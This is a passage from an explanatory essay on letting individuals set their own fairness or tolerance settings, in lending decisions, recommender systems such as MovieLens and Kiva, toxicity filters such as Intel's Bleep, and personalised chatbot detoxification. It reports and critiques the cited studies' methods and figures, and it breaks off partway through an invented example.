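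A bank therefore cannot find its overall gap by averaging its officers' gaps. In the table, that average is 2.5 points under both divisions. Wang and colleagues show, however, that the bank can calculate the overall gap without pooling the files if each officer reports how many men and women applied and how many of each the model approved.

They also give a limit on the overall gap. If no officer's gap exceeds g, the bank's gap is at most g + h, where h measures how unevenly men and women are spread across the officers:

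h = max |(m/w)(wₖ/mₖ) − 1|

Here w and m are the shares of women and men among all applicants, wₖ and mₖ are their shares among officer k's applicants, and the maximum is over all officers. With an even division, h is zero, so the bank's gap cannot exceed that of the most tolerant officer. But h grows quickly as the division becomes less even. If 55% of A's applicants and 45% of B's were women, h would be 0.22 and the limit would be 27 points, while the actual gap in the example would be only about five points. The limit is therefore of little use to a cautious bank unless the officers' applicants have nearly the same mix of women and men.

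Conversely, unequal treatment in different places can cancel out, as *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) points out. If one branch favours men by 20 points and another of the same size and mix favours women by 20, the bank's overall gap is zero. An auditor who looked only at the total would pass the bank, even though women at the first branch and men at the second had good reason to complain.

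### The same applicant before different officers

Personal settings also cause unequal treatment unrelated to gender. Officer A approves 40% of women and officer B approves 65%, so if they see similar applicants, at least 25 of every 100 women would get a loan from B and a refusal from A. For men the figure is at least 30. These differences are far larger than the five-point gap between men and women that B accepts. A refused applicant could reasonably object that the decision depended on which officer handled her application.

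Shah gives an extreme version of this problem for communities that each write their own fairness rule. If the rules only compare people within a community, a model can give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one, and still satisfy every rule perfectly. Preventing this requires a rule that compares people across communities, and somebody has to choose that rule for all of them.

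If applicants chose the setting themselves, they would have an obvious reason to choose whichever one got them a loan. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women at α = 0, and 52% of men and 50% of women at α = 1, and that raising α only removes approvals for men and adds approvals for women. Men would then choose 0 and women 1, and the bank would approve 60% of men and 50% of women. The gap would be ten points, compared with 20 at α = 0 and two at α = 1, and the bank would lend to more people than under either setting. It would also learn very little from the chosen values of α about what anyone considers fair.

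### Controlling the overall gap

One response is to accept the officers' differences and control who gets which file. Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, studied this for judges who decide whether to jail or release defendants. In their model, all judges estimate the risk of reoffending equally well, but each has a personal cut-off for each group. Courts often assign cases at random, but Valera and colleagues match cases to judges to make the decisions as accurate as possible overall while keeping the gap between groups within a limit.

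This approach was more accurate and fairer than random assignment on simulated data and real jail-or-release decisions. It controlled the gap even when half of the judges were biased against one group, and worked better when the pool included both harsh and lenient judges. Somebody still has to set the limit for the whole court. A defendant may also go to a harsher judge just to keep the court's totals within that limit, which is hard to justify to that defendant. If a bank did the same, it would be working around an officer's personal setting.

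A bank can also set a common standard and let individual officers add stricter demands. This can require larger changes to the scores than the officer's demand alone. In Shah's example from the previous section, applicants A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose the common standard allows a gap of at most 1/3 between neighbours, and an officer wants A and B to be within 1/6 of each other, and C and D as well. Moving every score by 1/12 would satisfy the officer, but it would also widen the gap between B and C to 1/2 and break the common standard. To satisfy both, A and D each have to move by 1/6, twice as far. Shah proves that for n applicants, this multiple can reach n/2, rounded down.

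A bank could also choose one value of α or δ for everybody. This is probably the best use of these methods in lending, since a bank could adjust its policy in seconds or use a different setting in each country. Even then, the bank would control only its own decisions, and Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that decision-makers who are each fair can be unfair in combination.

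In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of approval. In the second group, half of the people have a 100% chance and the other half 50%, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 93.75% in the first group and averages 87.5% in the second. Two banks with identical settings could therefore each show no gap between the groups, while people who applied to both would face a gap of more than six points. Dwork and Ilvento do not think this gap should be removed regardless of the consequences, because the second application brought everyone's chances closer together. Forcing the group averages to match could mean treating all of these people alike and discarding useful information about them.

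## Recommenders that let each user name the sensitive attributes

A recommender makes a separate list for every user, so it can give people different fairness settings more easily than a bank can. If one viewer doesn't want her gender to influence which films are recommended to her, the system can try to ignore it for her and still use it for someone who finds it helpful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, built a system that lets users select the attributes that should not affect their own recommendations. Users then make the choice for output about themselves, although the people who make or sell the recommended items also have a stake in it.

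### Filtering gender out of a viewing history

Many recommenders learn from records of who watched or bought what, and have no gender field to delete. They represent each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. Men and women on average watch different films, so an embedding that predicts someone's next film also reveals their gender.

Li and colleagues measured this with a million ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. They trained a standard recommender on the ratings, then trained classifiers to predict users' gender and age group from its embeddings. The AUC was 0.79 for gender and 0.84 for age group. For gender, AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a random man, so random guessing would give 0.5.

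Their remedy is a filter, a small neural network that converts a user's embedding into a new one without the unwanted information. They train it against a classifier. The classifier practises guessing gender from the filtered embeddings, and then the filter and the recommender adjust so that the recommendations stay good but the guesses get worse. The two sides take turns, and training minimises:

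L = L_rec − λ Σ L_k, summed over the attributes k in Q

L_rec is the penalty for poor recommendations, Q is the set of attributes the user selected, and L_k is the classifier's error when it guesses attribute k. The minus sign rewards the filter for the classifier's mistakes. A higher λ removes more information and makes the recommendations worse. In the extreme case, the filter would give everyone the same embedding, which would reveal nothing but be useless for recommending films. The developer sets λ, and so still decides how much influence the user's selected attributes may have.

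Li and colleagues aim for counterfactual fairness, but a low AUC doesn't prove that a system achieves it. Suppose viewers have either conventional or unconventional tastes, in equal numbers among men and women. A system shows romances to conventional women and unconventional men, and action films to everyone else. Nobody could guess a viewer's gender from the film, yet the system would have shown every viewer the other genre if their gender had been different.

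### Why a filter for every combination does not scale

A user who can protect gender and age has three possible requests: gender, age, or both. The simplest solution is to train a separate filter for each request. K attributes have 2^K − 1 non-empty combinations, so three attributes need seven filters and ten need 1,023. Letting users choose any combination of the 20 features in Luo and colleagues' credit data would take 1,048,575 filters.

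Li and colleagues' alternative is to train one filter per attribute and average the outputs. For a user with embedding r who selects gender and age, the new embedding is:

r* = ½ [f_gender(r) + f_age(r)]

This needs only K filters, but they interfere with each other. If the gender filter removed only gender, its output would still reveal age, and so would any average that included it. Training therefore pushes the gender filter to also remove some information about age. A user who selects only gender then loses information that she was happy for the system to use.

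The table shows the effect on MovieLens. For each user, Li and colleagues mixed one film the user had rated with 100 the user had not, and counted how often the rated film appeared in the top five. Without any filter, it did for 64.7% of users.

| Attributes selected | Separate filters | Averaged filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| Age | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| Occupation | 62.9% | 62.3% |
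| Gender and age | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| Gender and occupation | 62.4% | 63.1% |
| Age and occupation | 62.1% | 63.0% |

The losses were small, at most 2.6 percentage points. Both kinds of filter also hid most of the information about gender and age. The AUC for gender fell from 0.79 to 0.53 with separate filters and 0.55 with averaged ones, and the AUC for age fell from 0.84 to 0.56 and 0.58, respectively.

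With averaging, though, a user who protects both gender and occupation gets better recommendations than one who protects gender alone, perhaps because each filter's output keeps information that the other's has lost. Users who care only about good films could therefore benefit from protecting a second attribute.

The other dataset was much smaller, with 1,231 insurance customers and 21 products. With one of the four recommenders, the share of customers whose real choice appeared in the top three fell from 68.2% to between 61.2% and 65.8%, depending on the filter. The leakage figures are less certain here. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on a fifth of the customers, about 246 people, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least about 0.04. Several of the filtered results are around 0.55, which is consistent with either no leakage or a fair amount.

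### One model with a switch for each attribute

In *Selective Fairness in Recommendation via Prompts*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022) imagined "fairness switches" that users could flip at any time. A listener might usually want songs that are popular with people her age, but turn age off for an evening to hear something else. Wu and colleagues kept one large recommender fixed and trained a small add-on for each combination of attributes. Each combination takes less computation than training a separate recommender, but the number of combinations still doubles with every new attribute.

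*Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (Zhu, Zhang and Yang, 2024) avoids the doubling by adding information instead of removing it. Its model splits a user's embedding into several parts. One part holds general tastes, and training removes all the listed attributes from it. Each other part holds what the original embedding revealed about one attribute. When a user asks for recommendations, the model combines the general part with the parts for attributes the user has not protected. If the user protects gender, the model replaces the gender part with zeros. For 20 attributes, the model needs 21 encoders (the networks that produce the parts) and can serve any combination of protected attributes without retraining.

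Zhu and colleagues compared the three approaches on MovieLens, using a newer recommender that accounts for the order of a user's films. "Hits" is the share of cases in which the film the user actually chose ranked in the top ten of 100.

| Method | AUC, gender protected | Hits | Average AUC, all three protected | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.755 | 81.0% | 0.688 | 81.0% |
| Li and colleagues, separate filters | 0.637 | 74.7% | 0.623 | 73.8% |
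| Wu and colleagues | 0.518 | 74.2% | 0.517 | 68.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.554 | 79.8% | 0.546 | 79.0% |

Zhu and colleagues' method loses the least accuracy by a wide margin, while Wu and colleagues' method hides the attributes slightly better. Gender was harder to hide in data from the shopping site Taobao. The AUC for predicting it fell from 0.708 to 0.594 with Zhu and colleagues' method, and fell less with the other two.

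Li and colleagues' filters leaked more in this test than in the original one. Part of the difference comes from the newer recommender, but even with an older one that both teams used, the AUC for gender was 0.65 in the new test and 0.54 in the original. The teams prepared the data differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Li and colleagues had checked their filters with classifiers of the same design as those the filters had trained against, and a filter that defeats one kind of classifier may leave information that another can detect. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) also reports that some information remains after this kind of training. In one test, a classifier's accuracy on gender, averaged over men and women, fell from 69% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

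Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave some overlap between attributes. If a user protects gender but not occupation, the recommender keeps the occupation information, including whatever it reveals about gender. They count this as an advantage because it preserves accuracy. A nurse who doesn't want her occupation used to recommend films aimed at women would probably disagree, but the switch lets her prevent this only by giving up occupation-based recommendations altogether.

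None of these systems lets the user choose how strongly to protect an attribute. Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) make this criticism in *Post-Training Fairness Control* and offer five levels of protection from a single round of training. Each level has its own small network, and the training penalises any user's embedding that reveals more about the attribute at a stricter level than at a looser one. In one test, moving from level 1 to level 5, the strictest, reduced the gap between men's and women's recommendations from 0.271 to 0.189, leaving about 70% of it, and lowered the ranking score from 0.202 to 0.191. The experiments test this choice of level only for gender, whereas the earlier systems let users choose which attributes to protect.

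### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders can use a language model that reads a description of the user's history and names the next item. *UP5* (2023) describes a learned prompt for each sensitive attribute. The prompt is a short string of numbers that goes in front of the text and steers the model away from using that attribute. A separate module combines these prompts when several attributes need protection. In principle, a user could choose which attributes to protect.

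*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) uses a version of null-space projection, which He and colleagues compared with their profession classifier. It deletes the directions in the model's internal representation that reveal gender. The developer controls when the deletion stops by setting τ, a bias tolerance threshold for leakage. The paper measures leakage as the average distance of the AUC from 0.5.

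Cui and colleagues add an adapter with two gates to handle several attributes at once. The first gate uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute's projection. The second restores some of the useful information that the projections removed. The design does not take a user's choice as input. A developer could perhaps let users set the first gate's weights, since each attribute has its own projection, but Cui and colleagues do not test this.

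The method was tested on MovieLens with the smallest version of Llama 3.2. Before debiasing, the leakage gap for gender was 21.9 points, and the model ranked the right film first in 58.0% of cases. Removing gender alone reduced the gap to 0.9 points but lowered the first-place rate to 39.7%. When the full adapter removed gender, age and occupation together, the average gap was 0.17 points and the first-place rate was 56.1%.

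Those last figures are impressive but hard to explain from the formula. The first gate's weights must sum to one, so if it weights the three attributes equally, it removes only a third of the signal along each attribute's directions, assuming the attributes don't overlap. A new classifier should be able to detect the remaining two-thirds. Either something else in training removes the rest, or the test fails to detect it.

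### Simulated choices

No real user chose an attribute in any of these experiments, including those by Wu, Chen and Cui and their colleagues. Li and colleagues simulated the choices during training by selecting each attribute independently with a 50% probability. Zhu and colleagues drew combinations at random. Both teams then tested one combination at a time, as if every user had made the same request.

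The results therefore show that a system can respond to a request, but not which requests people would make or whether they would like the recommendations. Real choices may also not be random, which could affect privacy. If women chose to filter out gender more often than men did, that choice would be a clue to a user's gender, even with a perfect filter.

The accuracy scores have a related weakness. They measure how often the system predicts films that the user watched, and people may have found those films through recommendations that reflected their gender. Someone who turns gender off may want different films, yet the test counts a film she would love as an error if she hasn't already watched it. Only a study with real users could distinguish such films from bad recommendations.

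Each attribute also needs labels, as with the profession classifier, so users can choose only from what the platform has recorded, such as gender, age and occupation in MovieLens. A viewer who suspects that the system has inferred her religion can't switch that off unless enough other users have disclosed theirs. The method of Wu and colleagues also takes the user's own attributes as input, so a shopper would have to give the system her gender for it to learn to ignore it.

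### Tolerance inferred from past behaviour

In an older line of work, the system infers users' tolerance from their history instead of giving them a switch. This work also addresses a different kind of fairness, toward the providers of the recommended items. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, studied Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to low-income entrepreneurs in more than 80 countries. Part of Kiva's mission is to give regions equal access to capital, so they treated each of eight regions as a provider. Here the lender is the user and the borrowers are affected people.

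An ordinary recommender first estimates how interested a lender is in each loan. Liu and Burke's method then builds a new list one loan at a time and gives a bonus to regions that are not on it yet. For a loan v from region d, the score is:

score = P(v | u) + λ × τ_u × P(d | u), if d is not yet on the list

score = P(v | u), if d is already on the list

P(v | u) is the estimated interest of lender u in the loan. P(d | u) is a weight for the region, which is the same for every region by default. The developer sets λ, the general strength of the bonus. The lender's personal tolerance is τ_u, and here a higher number means that the lender accepts more variety. Liu and Burke calculate it from I(d | u), the share of the lender's past activity that went to each region:

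τ_u = −Σ I(d | u) log I(d | u)

This is the entropy of the lender's history, a standard measure of variety. It is zero if all the loans went to one region and highest if they were spread evenly. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but a different base multiplies every lender's tolerance by the same factor, which a change in λ can cancel.

In an invented example with four regions, two lenders have each made 20 loans. The list already contains a loan from Africa. The next candidates are another African loan, with estimated interest of 0.60 for both lenders, and a loan from Oceania, with 0.50. Each region has a weight of 0.25, λ is 0.4 and the logarithm is natural.

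| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Past loans to Africa, Asia, South America, Oceania | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 17, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shares | 0.25 each | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Tolerance τ | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Bonus for a new region | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Score of the loan from Oceania | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Score of the second African loan | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For lender A, τ = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39. For lender B, τ = −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 × ln 0.05) = 0.59. Lender A therefore sees the loan from Oceania next, and lender B sees another loan from Africa.

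A third lender who had made all her loans in Africa would have a tolerance of zero, so the bonus for other regions would be zero however high Kiva set λ. The same is true of a new lender who has made only one loan, since one loan always goes to one region. Liu and Burke recognise that their method has trouble with new users and plan to look for other ways to estimate tolerance.

### What the borrowers lose

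Lender B gets a list that fits her habits, and the borrower in Oceania loses a chance to be seen. That loss can matter a good deal, because a loan stays on Kiva only briefly before it is fully funded or drops off the site.

Liu and Burke tested the method on eight months of Kiva lending, after grouping similar loans and keeping 9,999 active lenders. Kiva had no recommender at the time, so they simulated one. Before re-ranking, Oceania accounted for 2.0% of the loan groups but only 0.2% of the recommendations, and the average list covered 34% of the eight regions. Re-ranking raised coverage to between 69% and 70% with a 5% fall in ranking quality, whether tolerances were personal or the same for everyone.

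On Kiva, respecting personal tolerances made almost no difference to how many regions appeared, but on FilmTrust, a set of film ratings, it reduced the share of providers that appeared. For the same 5% fall in ranking quality, the average FilmTrust list covered 69% of providers with a common tolerance and 65% with personal ones. But FilmTrust has no data on providers, so Liu and Burke invented ten and assigned the films to them at random. Viewers can't have had preferences among these providers, so differences in "tolerance" must have come from chance and from how many films each viewer had rated.

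Even with real providers, a narrow history has several possible explanations. Lender B may care especially about Africa, or she may have chosen from whatever Kiva displayed first, or joined after a campaign about one country. A lender who sees more African loans because of her low score will probably make more of them, which will lower her score further. Liu and Burke never asked lenders how much variety they would accept, so the method assumes that their past loans show this.

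The habit may also be the problem that the fairness measure is meant to correct. Burke argued in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) that a recommender for Kiva might need to preserve a fair distribution of capital "in the face of well-known biases of users". If lenders neglect a region because of prejudice, their histories will show little variety, so the system will exempt them from the correction and show most of the promoted loans to lenders who already fund neglected regions.

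Later research has kept the idea, including *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023), which describes tests with 4,005 Kiva lenders and two fairness goals. One goal promotes loans in an unusual size category, and the other promotes loans to the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The system uses entropy to estimate how compatible each lender is with each goal. Most lenders who were compatible with one goal were also compatible with the other, so the same people would receive both kinds of promoted loan.

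### One's own data and other people's visibility

A user who tells a film site to ignore her gender decides how the site may use information about her, and she can switch gender back on if the recommendations get worse. The tolerance in Liu and Burke's method instead determines how often other people appear in recommendations. A borrower whom lenders never see cannot change the setting or find out what it is.

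Some systems let users make this second kind of choice directly. *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how users can build their own recommenders on top of a platform's. Each user picks the sensitive attribute, which is an attribute of the recommended items, not of the user. On a social network, for instance, someone could ask for a balance of men and women among the suggested accounts. This is at least a deliberate choice, unlike a tolerance inferred from history. But users can also choose not to ask for balance, and the people being recommended have no say in the decision.

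*Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (2022) provides a little evidence of how real people judge such lists. Crowd workers compared film recommendations from a platform's system with those from a user-side system called Consul. They judged Consul's lists about as relevant or slightly less so, and more varied in release date. However, the workers did not choose the attribute, and a film's age is much less sensitive than a person's gender.

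*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that users may bring their own biases to fairness controls and suggests that platforms set limits. Kiva could, for example, guarantee every region a minimum share of recommendations and let lenders ask for more variety. Even a lender with a tolerance of zero could not lower that minimum.

Letting users switch off a sensitive attribute in their own data can also affect providers. If many women switched off gender, a film that had reached them mainly because other women liked it might lose much of its audience. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution that better personalisation for users can widen the differences in how often providers appear. A platform that offered only the switches from Li and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues would still need to check which providers' work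 had become harder to find.

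## Offensive-language controls set for each person

A filter for offensive language can use a different setting for each reader, because hiding a comment from one person leaves it visible to everyone else. The threshold here limits how offensive a text may be, and many of the texts being filtered attack people for their gender or race.

### How far readers disagree

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 online comments each. The comments came from a pool of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", where toxic could mean insulting, profane, threatening, sexually harassing or hostile to someone's identity.

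All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Kumar and colleagues had picked many of the comments because they were likely to divide people, so agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher. Raters also disagreed about why comments were toxic. Among the comments that all five considered toxic, they chose the same set of labels, such as insult or threat, for only 0.4%.

Some of the disagreement was related to people's identities, experiences and beliefs. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of such comments as for those who had not. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. For people who had seen others attacked online, the odds were only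 0.78 times as high as for those who had not, perhaps because they had become used to such attacks.

### A cut-off for each person

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether personal thresholds would help. They used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. A filter can use this score to hide every comment above a cut-off. The best single cut-off for everyone matched people's preferences about what to see only 37% of the time. With a separate cut-off for each person, the average was 68%, which the paper reports as an improvement of 86%.

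The real benefit is probably much smaller. An accuracy of 37% is worse than a coin toss, so the common cut-off was easy to beat. Kumar and colleagues had chosen it to maximise F1, which does not count harmless comments that the filter correctly leaves alone. Elsewhere, they used a common cut-off of 0.75, and judging by their figures, it matched the raters' median verdict on about 72% of comments. A median verdict is easier to predict than each person's wishes, but a more sensible common cut-off would still have reduced the apparent benefit of personal ones.

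Each personal cut-off was also judged on the same 20 ratings from one person that were used to choose it, and the paper describes no test on further comments. Suppose someone wants to hide 7 of 20 comments, and the toxicity scores are random. Hiding nothing would be right for 13 comments, or 65%. The cut-off that best fits that person's answers would be right for about 69% on average, even though the scores contain no information. A fair test would use some of a person's ratings to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it.

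For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off was zero, which hides everything. A slider can't give these people a usable feed, because Perspective doesn't rank comments the way they do. It scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although no rater found the comment toxic. Of the 100 comments whose toxicity it most underestimated, 39 attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. A reader who doesn't mind swearing but wants to avoid homophobia needs separate controls for the two.

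Giving each demographic group its own cut-off improved accuracy much less than giving each person one. Grouping people by age helped most, but it raised accuracy only to 44%. A platform therefore can't learn much about someone's tolerance from their age or race.

A personal cut-off also depends on the scorer. The median cut-off in the study was 0.61 on Perspective's scale, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. A site that had stored its readers' cut-offs would need new ones for its next scorer.

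### Bleep and "some" racism

In March 2021, the chip maker Intel presented Bleep, a program that detected offensive speech in the voice chat of online games and bleeped it out before the player heard it. According to Vice's *Intel’s Dystopian Anti-Harassment AI Lets Users Opt In for ‘Some’ Racism*, players could set each of nine categories of abuse to none, some, most or all. The categories included misogyny, white nationalism, and racism and xenophobia. The N-word had its own on-off switch. Bleep ran on the player's computer and changed only what that player heard.

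Screenshots of the settings spread about three weeks later, mostly as a joke. In CityNews' *Intel's AI censor 'Bleep' to battle video game hate speech* (2021), the esports organiser Victor Ly asked whether misogyny needed a sliding scale and answered, "There should really just be a switch." Vice was more worried about who would be held responsible, since players who shouted slurs could tell their targets to turn on Bleep, just as they already told them to use the mute button.

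Some of the mockery rested on a misreading. The settings screen, transcribed in Know Your Meme's *Intel Bleep*, has the question "How much should we bleep?" and an explanation that "some" affects only the most offensive speech. Critics instead took "some" to mean how much racism a player wanted to hear. Even so, every setting below "all" lets some racism through, and a critic could fairly object to a menu that offers milder racism as an ordinary preference.

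Intel replied that people want different things in different situations. Kim Pallister, who managed Intel's gaming solutions team, gave the example of playing with friends (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Some players welcomed the program. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a trans woman who heard transphobia and misogyny in almost every game and was tired of muting people one at a time.

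Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users, making an extra effort to include Black and LGBT people. They showed participants Bleep and had them try four kinds of filter on a mock news feed filled with comments from Kumar and colleagues' collection. Several participants had good reasons to leave abuse visible. A comedian who had received rape threats wanted to see threatening messages because they could warn her of danger offline. Another woman wanted to know if someone she followed began posting misogyny so that she could unfollow them.

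Participants also raised the problem of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Some Black players might not mind the N-word from Black friends but want Bleep to cover it when a stranger says it. One participant said that "twink" could be derogatory from a straight person but harmless between gay friends.

These examples are a good argument against one rule for everybody, but they also count against Bleep's design. The player in the example needs a control that depends on who is speaking, and both an on-off switch and a scale would apply the same setting to friends and strangers. Jhaver and colleagues recommend letting users make exceptions for particular people or groups.

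The scales were also hard to understand. One man moved a slider and could not see why it hid one insult but not another that seemed just as bad. Others complained about the work of setting the controls. A woman who used social media to relax during her lunch break said "this is supposed to be fun!" and did not want to configure anything.

Letting people describe what they want can reduce this work. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) propose a filter based on a language model that lets users block a new category or unblock an old one by changing the prompt. Other systems infer a person's tolerance from their reactions, much as the Kiva recommender inferred it from past loans.

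### Inferring sensitivity from ratings

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) used inferred tolerances to adjust what a chatbot writes. Their data came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. They used Perspective to score each answer for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

They first turn each rating ρ into a dislike weight:

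d = 1 − ρ/100

A user's sensitivity to category c is then the average score in that category of all the answers she rated, with the answers she disliked counting for more:

s_c = Σ (d × τ_c) / Σ d

Here τ_c is Perspective's score for an answer in category c, and each sum runs over the user's rated answers. In an invented example, a woman has rated three answers.

| Answer | Rating | Dislike weight | Insult score | Weight × score |
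|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Second | 50 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Third | 10 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| Sum | | 1.5 | | 0.465 |

Her sensitivity to insults is 0.465/1.5 = 0.31, where a higher number is supposed to mean that she tolerates less. If she had given the most insulting answer 90 and the mildest 10, her sensitivity would have been 0.12.

### Three places to intervene

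A developer can use this profile before, during or after the model writes its answer, without retraining the model. Diaconescu and colleagues compared seven methods, including at least one at each stage.

URIAL, a method that works before generation, puts a general safety instruction and three examples in front of the user's question. The examples are chosen for the category to which the user seems most sensitive. This works with almost any model, but the model may ignore the guidance or apply it too broadly.

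Classifier-guided decoding works during generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a score. The method lowers that score for candidates that would make the text offensive to this user:

new score = old score − α × Σ s_c × τ_c

The sum runs over the six categories, and α sets the strength. The toxicity scores τ_c here come from a different classifier, Detoxify, because Perspective is used later to evaluate the results.

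Suppose only identity attacks matter and α is 10,000, the value used in the experiments. The model is choosing between "violent", which has a score of 12 and a toxicity of 0.004, and "peaceful", which has a score of 11 and a toxicity of 0.001. For a user with a sensitivity of 0.05, the penalties are 2 and 0.5, so the scores become 10 and 10.5 and the model writes "peaceful". If the user's sensitivity is 0.01 instead, the scores become 11.6 and 10.9 and the model writes "violent".

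Once a model has generated its answers, a developer can only choose among them. In candidate re-ranking, the model writes eight answers, and a separate program picks the one whose toxicity best fits the user's profile. An auditor can inspect all eight and check the choice, but the program cannot write a better answer if none of them suits the user.

### The best score and the least personal method

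Diaconescu and colleagues tested the methods on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with 200 prompts, and repeated the test three times. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the new answer and the answer the user had rated highest in PRISM, defined as the average difference in their six Perspective scores. The table shows how much each method reduced that distance compared with the unmodified model, and whether the changes matched individual profiles.

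| Method | Stage | Reduction in distance | Match with personal profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and examples (URIAL) | Before | 47.4% | Near chance |
| Steering internal activity | During | 34.6% | Better |
| Classifier-guided decoding | During | 33.6% | Better |
| Re-ranking, simple distance | After | 31.2% | Better |
| Contrasting good and toxic styles | During | 28.9% | Near chance |
| Re-ranking, adjusted for correlated categories | After | 28.5% | Better |
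| Rewriting the prompt | Before | 28.4% | Near chance |

All seven methods brought answers closer to what users had preferred. The ranking of the lower six is uncertain because some results varied by more than eight points between runs. In one tuning run, the contrast method reduced the distance by only 2%, compared with 28.9% at the same setting in the main test.

URIAL did best on distance but was among the least personal methods. Diaconescu and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to making the text milder for everyone. If most people's favourite answers are mild, a method can get closer to those answers without using anything specific to one person. A developer who looked only at distance could therefore present a stricter common default as personalisation.

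### Testing for a personal fit

To separate the two effects, Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether each method reduced toxicity most in the categories that each user was unusually sensitive to. The invented figures below illustrate this check with two users and two categories.

| | Ann, insults | Ann, threats | Ben, insults | Ben, threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
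| Reduction by method X | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reduction by method Y | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Method X removes twice as much toxicity in total, but the test first subtracts the average across users from every figure. Method X's reductions were the same for both people, so they all become zero. For method Y, Ann's reductions become +0.03 for insults and −0.03 for threats, exactly proportional to her sensitivities, which become +0.10 and −0.10.

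The test measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Diaconescu and colleagues took the median over all users, then randomly shuffled the profiles among them and recalculated it. A method that fits people individually should score clearly higher with the true profiles than with the shuffled ones.

Even a method that passes this test may not be personal. Someone who often asks about religion will probably get answers that score relatively high for identity attacks, both in the ratings that form her profile and in the test. A method that halved every toxicity score for every user would reduce hers most in that category, where her profile is also highest. A better test would be to answer the same question twice, once with the user's own profile and once with a stranger's, and compare the results.

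### What the adjustments cost

The methods also affected the model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. URIAL gave the lowest accuracy, and prompt rewriting also did poorly. The contrast method preserved the most knowledge.

Diaconescu and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The contrast method also did best on this measure. Stronger steering can damage fluency without making the text suit users better. When the researchers raised the strength of classifier-guided decoding from 10,000 to 15,000 in a tuning run, perplexity rose from 2.6 to 7.5, and the reduction in distance fell from 33.6% to 26.8%.

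The benefits varied by group. Prompt rewriting moved answers further from the preferences of users of mixed race, while URIAL worked well for them. Classifier-guided decoding gave large improvements for Asian and Hispanic or Latino users. The groups differed in size and the test had only 200 prompts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Rewriting can make an answer worse because it changes the question. One user, whose profile showed sensitivity to insults, asked about men falsely accused of sexual harassment. The rewriting program turned this into a request about "unjust accusations against men regarding sexual misconduct", and the answer was 67% further from the one the user preferred. URIAL, which did not change the question, reduced the distance by 65%.

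A method can also change the substance of an answer while improving its score. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unmodified model focused on wars and terrorism. With classifier-guided decoding for a user sensitive to identity attacks, it emphasised compassion and tolerance, and the distance fell by 94.5%. The second answer may well be fairer, but a user who dislikes attacks on Muslims might still want to read about the history of religious wars, and she would not know that her profile had affected the answer.

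### Exposure that looks like sensitivity

A more basic flaw in the profiles is that the sensitivity formula averages the toxicity of what people saw. In an invented example, Dana hates insults but has seen only mild answers, while Eli has seen much more insulting ones and doesn't mind them.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Insult scores of the answers | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Ratings | 100, 50, 0 | 80, 80, 80 |
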